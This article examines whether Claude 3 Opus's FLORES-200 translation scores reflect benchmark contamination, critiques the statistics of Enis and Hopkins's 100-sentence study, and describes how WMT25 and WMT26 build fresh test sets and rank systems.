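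Meta made FLORES-200 and Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both audits. Meta could search the model's training data for the benchmark's 2,009 public sentences in each of the 200 or so languages. A match in English would be weak evidence of contamination, because the English sentences come from public web pages. But a match in Tamil or Yoruba would very likely come from the benchmark, because translators wrote those sentences for it.

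## Claude 3 Opus tested on 100 sentences per language pair

Outsiders can't search Anthropic's training data or see the token probabilities that most detectors need, but they can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on a public test with its scores on text too new for it to have seen. Enis and Hopkins (2024), in *From LLM to NMT*, did this with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released in March 2024. They tested only 100 sentences per translation direction, and concluded that Claude had probably trained on FLORES-200 and that it still translated better than the best specialized systems in 11 of 72 directions.

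The study covers translation between English and 36 other languages, from French and Spanish to Tigrinya and Somali. Enis and Hopkins compared Claude with Google Translate and NLLB-54B, the largest version of the translation model that Meta released alongside FLORES-200. They randomly drew 100 sentences from the public FLORES test split and used the same 100 for every language. Claude's prompt contained eight example translations from the FLORES development split, followed by the sentence to translate.

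The newer text came from BBC News. Translated BBC articles tend to reuse the original's photographs, so the researchers paired articles using Google's reverse image search. They then matched sentences with LASER, a Meta tool that rates how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are. They kept only pairs whose English article appeared after September 1, 2023, when Claude's training data ended, and tested 100 sentences per language.

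### The case for a leak

Raw scores on the two tests aren't comparable. Translating into English, NLLB averages a chrF++ score of 60.8 on FLORES and 52.1 on the BBC sentences, which probably reflects looser translations and imperfect matching. Enis and Hopkins therefore compared the gaps between systems, in four steps:

1. If no system has seen either test, the gap between two systems should be about the same on both.
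2. For translation into English, the gap between Google Translate and NLLB is about the same on both.
3. Claude does better on FLORES than on the BBC sentences, relative to either system.
4. Claude has therefore overfitted FLORES, which inflates its relative performance by 1 to 2 percentage points.

Averaging the paper's chrF++ scores over the 36 languages gives these gaps:

| Direction and test | Claude minus NLLB | Google minus NLLB |
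|---|---|---|
| Into English, FLORES | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Into English, BBC | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Out of English, FLORES | +0.8 | +3.5 |
| Out of English, BBC | −1.6 | +6.5 |

Claude's lead over NLLB in translation into English is 1.0 chrF++ points smaller on the BBC sentences than on FLORES, while Google's is 0.2 points smaller. The paper's "1 to 2 percentage points" appears to refer to relative gains, since Claude's average lead falls from 2.3% to 0.8% of NLLB's score, a drop of 1.5 percentage points.

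### How certain the one-point shift is

The estimated shift varies widely by language. From Turkish into English, Claude led NLLB by 3.7 points on FLORES and trailed it by 0.4 on the BBC sentences, a shift of 4.1 in the direction a leak would produce. From Burmese into English, Claude trailed by 6.9 points on FLORES and led by 2.2 on the BBC sentences, a shift of 9.1 in the opposite direction.

The average shift is much steadier. The 36 shifts have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so their mean has a standard error of 2.3/√36 ≈ 0.38 and a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.8 points. In 29 of the 36 languages, the shift is in the direction a leak would produce. Measured against Google instead of NLLB, the average shift is 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.6. Claude's relative advantage on FLORES is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

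The second step in the argument is weaker than it looks, because the interval for the shift between Google and NLLB runs from −0.4 to 0.9 points. These data can't rule out that two supposedly uncontaminated systems shift nearly as much as Claude did.

These intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because every language used the same 100 FLORES sentences. For translation into English, the reference translations are also identical across the 36 languages. If those sentences happened to suit Claude's English, its scores would rise in all the languages, and averaging over languages would not remove the error. Using all 1,012 sentences of the public test split would have reduced this error, but Enis and Hopkins had a limited budget for Claude's API.

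### Other reasons why Claude could do better on FLORES

FLORES and the BBC sentences differ in subject and style. Professional translators produced the FLORES references, whereas a BBC journalist may rewrite a sentence for local readers. Looser references alone should have shrunk Claude's and Google's leads over NLLB by about the same amount, but Claude's shrank more. That could simply be because Claude's advantage over NLLB is larger on the children's and travel texts that make up much of FLORES than on news.

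The solved examples are another possible cause. In both tests, Claude saw eight FLORES sentence pairs before each test sentence. These examples matched the style of the FLORES references but not the BBC ones. NLLB and Google Translate use no examples, so only Claude could benefit from the match. Lu and colleagues found a related effect in newer models, whose gains from extra examples stopped or reversed when Bible verses replaced FLORES sentences. Enis and Hopkins also tuned the number of examples and the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, but they don't state which sentences they tuned on. If those were FLORES sentences, the settings would favor FLORES too.

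Running Claude zero-shot on both tests, or with BBC examples on both, would separate this effect from a leak by removing the advantage of matching examples. If the one-point shift remained, a leak would be a better explanation.

The BBC sentences have a problem of their own. For translation out of English, Google's scores on them are implausibly high:

| Direction | Google, FLORES | Google, BBC | Claude, BBC | NLLB, BBC |
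|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Swahili | 63.9 | 89.3 | 69.4 | 68.7 |
| English to Somali | 43.6 | 82.0 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| English to Tigrinya | 25.7 | 63.3 | 26.0 | 34.7 |

Enis and Hopkins suggest that BBC staff may translate an English article with Google Translate and then edit the result, which would make the reference partly Google's own output. They therefore dropped Google from the BBC comparison out of English, leaving NLLB as the only control. Against NLLB, Claude's shift is 2.4 points out of English, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.6, and smaller into English. The researchers infer that language models may be more prone to contamination when translating out of English. However, edited machine translation may also resemble NLLB's output more than Claude's, which would lower Claude's relative score on the BBC sentences even without contamination.

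The same habit could affect scores for translation into English, because a Swahili article edited from Google output may be unusually easy for Google to translate back. Google's lead over NLLB from Swahili into English was 2.5 points on FLORES and 6.1 points on the BBC sentences.

A third test in the study, of transcribed Maltese speech, had the same weakness. Google scored almost perfectly when translating Maltese into English. Even an excellent translator shouldn't score that high, because a sentence has many good translations. Enis and Hopkins think the makers of the test may have edited Google's output to produce the reference translations.

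A leak could still explain the shift. Kocyigit and colleagues found that including one copy of the test sentences and their translations in pre-training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's BLEU by about 2 points, so a small leak could produce an effect of this size. But the Claude study shows only that something about FLORES favored Claude, and the matching examples could have done that without a leak.

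In *Likely FLORES contamination for Claude 3 Opus*, a Hugging Face submission to a public list of contaminated benchmarks, David Stap of the University of Amsterdam presents the finding more firmly than the paper does. He quotes the paper's argument and summarizes it as "much worse relative performance" on the BBC sentences, but he adds no new test and lists the affected part of FLORES as "Unclear".

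### Testing one direction with the paired bootstrap

The claim that Claude is the best system in 11 directions needs a significance test for each direction, because averages across directions can't support it. Such a test is harder for translation scores than for accuracy, because BLEU and chrF++ pool the counts from all sentences before computing a score. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a study of generated computer code, points out that the average of BLEU scores for single snippets isn't the BLEU score of the whole test, so tests that work on per-item scores can't be used.

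The usual solution is the paired bootstrap, which Philipp Koehn proposed for translation in 2004. It builds a new test set of the same size by drawing sentences at random from the original with replacement, so some sentences appear more than once and others not at all. It then scores both systems on the new set and records the gap between their scores. This is repeated, often 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the recorded gaps is the confidence interval. The method is called paired because both systems are scored on the same sentences each time.

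A test of four sentences is small enough to work through completely. To keep the arithmetic short, let the score be the share of output words that match the reference, pooled over sentences:

| Sentence | Words | A's matches | B's matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 13 | 14 |
| All | 60 | 39 (65.0%) | 37 (61.7%) |

System A leads by 3.3 points. If the first draw gives sentences 1, 1, 3 and 2, A matches 8 + 8 + 7 + 11 = 34 of 50 words (68%) and B matches 28 (56%), so A leads by 12 points. If a second draw gives sentences 2, 2, 3 and 4, A matches 42 of 70 words and B matches 44, so B leads by 2.9 points.

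There are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely draws. A leads in 152, B leads in 48, and they tie in 56. A's lead on the original test therefore disappears or reverses in 41% of the draws, far too many to call the lead significant. The lead depends entirely on sentence 1, which many draws leave out. Without that sentence, B would be ahead by 32 matches to 31.

*Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair* (2026) tested real systems with 1,000 draws on 371 sentences of Pnar, a language of northeast India. A gap of 1.02 BLEU points from English into Pnar was not significant (interval −0.11 to 2.19), but a gap of 3.72 points elsewhere in the study was (3.16 to 4.30). The margins were about 0.6 to 1.2 points either way. Because margins shrink with the square root of the number of sentences, they would be about 1.9 times as wide on 100 sentences, or 1.1 to 2.2 points.

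Translation researchers often skip significance tests. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) cites a review of 769 translation papers, in which fewer than 30% of the recent ones included them. Enis and Hopkins don't test for significance either when they compare scores. They count a translation direction as a win for Claude whenever it has the highest chrF++ score.

### Eleven wins in 72 directions

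Claude's 11 wins on the BBC sentences include translation from Telugu, which is in the paper's tables but missing from the list in its text. The table below gives Claude's lead over the better of the two other systems in each direction. BLEU here is the paper's variant, which counts pieces of words.

| Direction | Lead in chrF++ | Lead in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| English to Thai | 4.43 | 0.73 |
| Russian to English | 1.62 | −0.20 |
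| Ukrainian to English | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| Telugu to English | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| Yoruba to English | 1.25 | −0.38 |
| Kyrgyz to English | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Bengali to English | 0.52 | 1.55 |
| English to Korean | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| French to English | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Nepali to English | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Korean to English | 0.06 | −2.05 |

Under BLEU, three of the wins disappear and three new ones appear, for translation from Amharic, Hindi and Uzbek into English. Metrics often disagree. *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) used the paired bootstrap to compare English-to-Russian systems and found that BLEU could not separate several of them, while COMET separated almost all of them.

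The paper doesn't publish the translations, so readers can't run the bootstrap themselves, but they can roughly estimate the sampling error from the scores. Into English, the gap between Claude and NLLB on the BBC sentences has a standard deviation of 1.5 chrF++ points across languages. If half of that variance is real variation between languages and half is sampling error, the gap in any one language has a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 95% margin of about 2.1. None of the nine wins into English reaches that margin. The English-to-Thai win does, but Claude's BLEU lead over Google there is below 1 point, and Google was ahead on FLORES.

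Even significant wins would need a further check, because the study makes 72 comparisons. If Claude were as good as a rival in all 72 directions, tests at the 5% level would still produce about 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 significant differences, about half of them in Claude's favor. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 97.5%.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each direction then needs a p-value of 0.05/72 ≈ 0.0007, which corresponds to a lead of 3.4 standard errors instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false win below 5%, but it misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false wins among the reported ones. It sorts the 72 p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/72, the second smallest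 with 0.05 × 2/72, and so on, then accepts all results up to and including the last one below its limit.

Enis and Hopkins count every highest score as a win, so the number of wins expected by chance is much larger than 3.6. If Claude, Google Translate and NLLB were equally good, each would come first in about a third of the 72 directions, or 24. Claude came first in 11. Google's advantage in translating out of English explains some of the shortfall, but Claude also came first in fewer directions into English than expected by chance, 9 of 36 instead of 12. The 11 wins are therefore no evidence that Claude was the best system in any particular direction.

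Counting wins also exaggerates small shifts. In translation into English, Claude came first in 21 languages on FLORES and in 9 on the BBC sentences, although its average standing changed by only about a point. In many languages the three systems were so close that a one-point shift could change their order.

### What 100 sentences can support

A test of 100 sentences can reveal a large gap, especially when the gap appears on both test sets. From Uzbek into English, Claude beat NLLB by 6.6 chrF++ points on FLORES and by 4.9 on the BBC sentences. From English into Hausa, it trailed NLLB by 6.4 points on FLORES and 5.7 on the BBC sentences. To produce either result by chance, sampling error would have to favor the same system in both sets of texts.

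Averages over many languages are also fairly reliable. When translating out of English, Claude scores an average of 1.6 points below NLLB on the BBC sentences, with an interval from 2.7 to 0.5 points below, so the paper's conclusion that Claude was weaker in that direction is well supported. Into English, Claude leads by an average of 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.9. Claude beat NLLB in 20 of the 36 languages, and tossing a coin for each language would produce 20 or more wins about 31% of the time.

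An average can hide a broken test, though. On the BBC sentences translated from English into Uzbek, the three systems scored 2.27, 2.21 and 2.20, while all three scored above 50 on FLORES. The BBC scores are probably so low because the references are in Cyrillic script and the systems wrote Uzbek in Latin script. Claude's 12 wins over NLLB in translation from English include this one, by 0.01 points.

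One hundred sentences are too few to detect a one-point effect in a single language. If the gap between two systems has a standard error of 1 point on 100 sentences, the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 points, and detecting a 1-point gap would take 2.8² × 100 ≈ 780 sentences. The leak argument requires measuring a 1-point shift in that gap between two test sets, which would take about 1,570 sentences in each because both gaps have sampling error. The public test split of FLORES is smaller than that, so a leak of this size in one language pair would be hard to show even with the whole test.

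Enis and Hopkins also used a non-significant result as evidence. They found that eight other language models, including GPT-4, performed better relative to NLLB in languages with more Wikipedia articles. Claude's scores into English showed no significant trend of this kind, so they described Claude as about as "resource-efficient" as NLLB, meaning that its quality depends no more than NLLB's on how much text a language has. But 36 languages with noisy scores may be too few to detect a real trend. A confidence interval for the slope would show whether a trend as steep as GPT-4's remains possible.

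Changing the prompt affected scores by more than most of the gaps between systems. Claude's chrF++ score for Yoruba to English rose from 43.8 to 47.1 when the researchers gave it whole articles instead of single sentences. That 3.3-point gain is more than twice Claude's 1.25-point lead in the same direction. Claude's score also varies by chance because the study ran it at a temperature of 0.7. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to remove this variation, since doing so can also change a model's average score.

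### Fresh test sets since 2025

WMT, the yearly machine translation competition, now normally follows the study's main idea of testing models on text newer than their training data. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built largely from recent material, including news from February 2025 and social media posts from March and April. All source texts were originally in the source language, which avoids translated style. The English part has about 46,000 words in 384 passages, compared with roughly 2,000 words in 100 FLORES sentences.

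WMT25 also avoids naming a winner when the scores don't justify one. Professional annotators and other bilingual speakers marked errors in the translations and, for most language pairs, rated each passage from 0 to 100. The organizers then compared systems passage by passage with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is suitable because the final score is an average of passage scores. Each system gets a range of ranks that extends up and down the list to the nearest systems that differ significantly from it. From English into Italian, four systems scored between 78.7 and 79.4 and share ranks 1 to 4. Multiple testing remains a problem because each ranking has 18 to 21 entries, which allow 153 to 210 comparisons, each with its own 5% error rate.

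Fresh text doesn't protect against every distortion. Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on Tencent's 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model, came first in the automatic ranking in all but one of the language pairs. Its developers had trained it to score well on automatic metrics similar to those in the ranking. Human raters preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the top group in 14 of 16 pairs. From English into Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on the automatic metrics, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Systems in that pair often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that many automatic metrics don't check for.

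Human ratings also have limits. For translation from English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, raters gave the professional reference translation 9.6 out of 100, and the correlation between raters' scores was only 0.17.

Enis and Hopkins's finding that language models struggle to match NLLB when translating out of English is now out of date. In WMT25, NLLB scored 24.1 from English into Icelandic, while Claude 4 scored 47.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.6. From English into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, they scored 75.6, 83.2 and 94.9 respectively. WMT25 used a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, which is much smaller than NLLB-54B, so the gaps partly reflect model size.

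WMT (2026) planned to have people rate nearly all systems submitted to its 2026 campaign in 23 directions, instead of using automatic scores to decide which ones deserved a human evaluation. To afford this, it planned to choose which systems to rate next as the evaluation progressed. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. After a warm-up in which raters judge every system, the program picks the next system with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With 18 systems, the leader gets about 29% of the later ratings, against 5.6% under equal allocation. In simulations on WMT data, this ranked the top systems more accurately for the same budget. Equal allocation, as in the Claude study, gives as many ratings to directions where one system is far ahead as to those where the systems are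 close.

WMT states that any human references for 2026 will be machine translations that people have edited or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed. A score such as chrF++ would then favor whichever system produced the first draft, as the BBC references seem to have favored Google. Human raters can judge a translation without the reference, so the official ranking is less exposed to this bias than a later study that computes chrF++ from the same files.

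A new test set can also become contaminated once it is released. WMT recommends its earlier test sets for development, and *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) used the WMT25 set to check how well its system picked the best of several candidate translations. Any model whose training data extends past the release of the WMT25 files may have seen them with their reference translations, so it needs a newer test.
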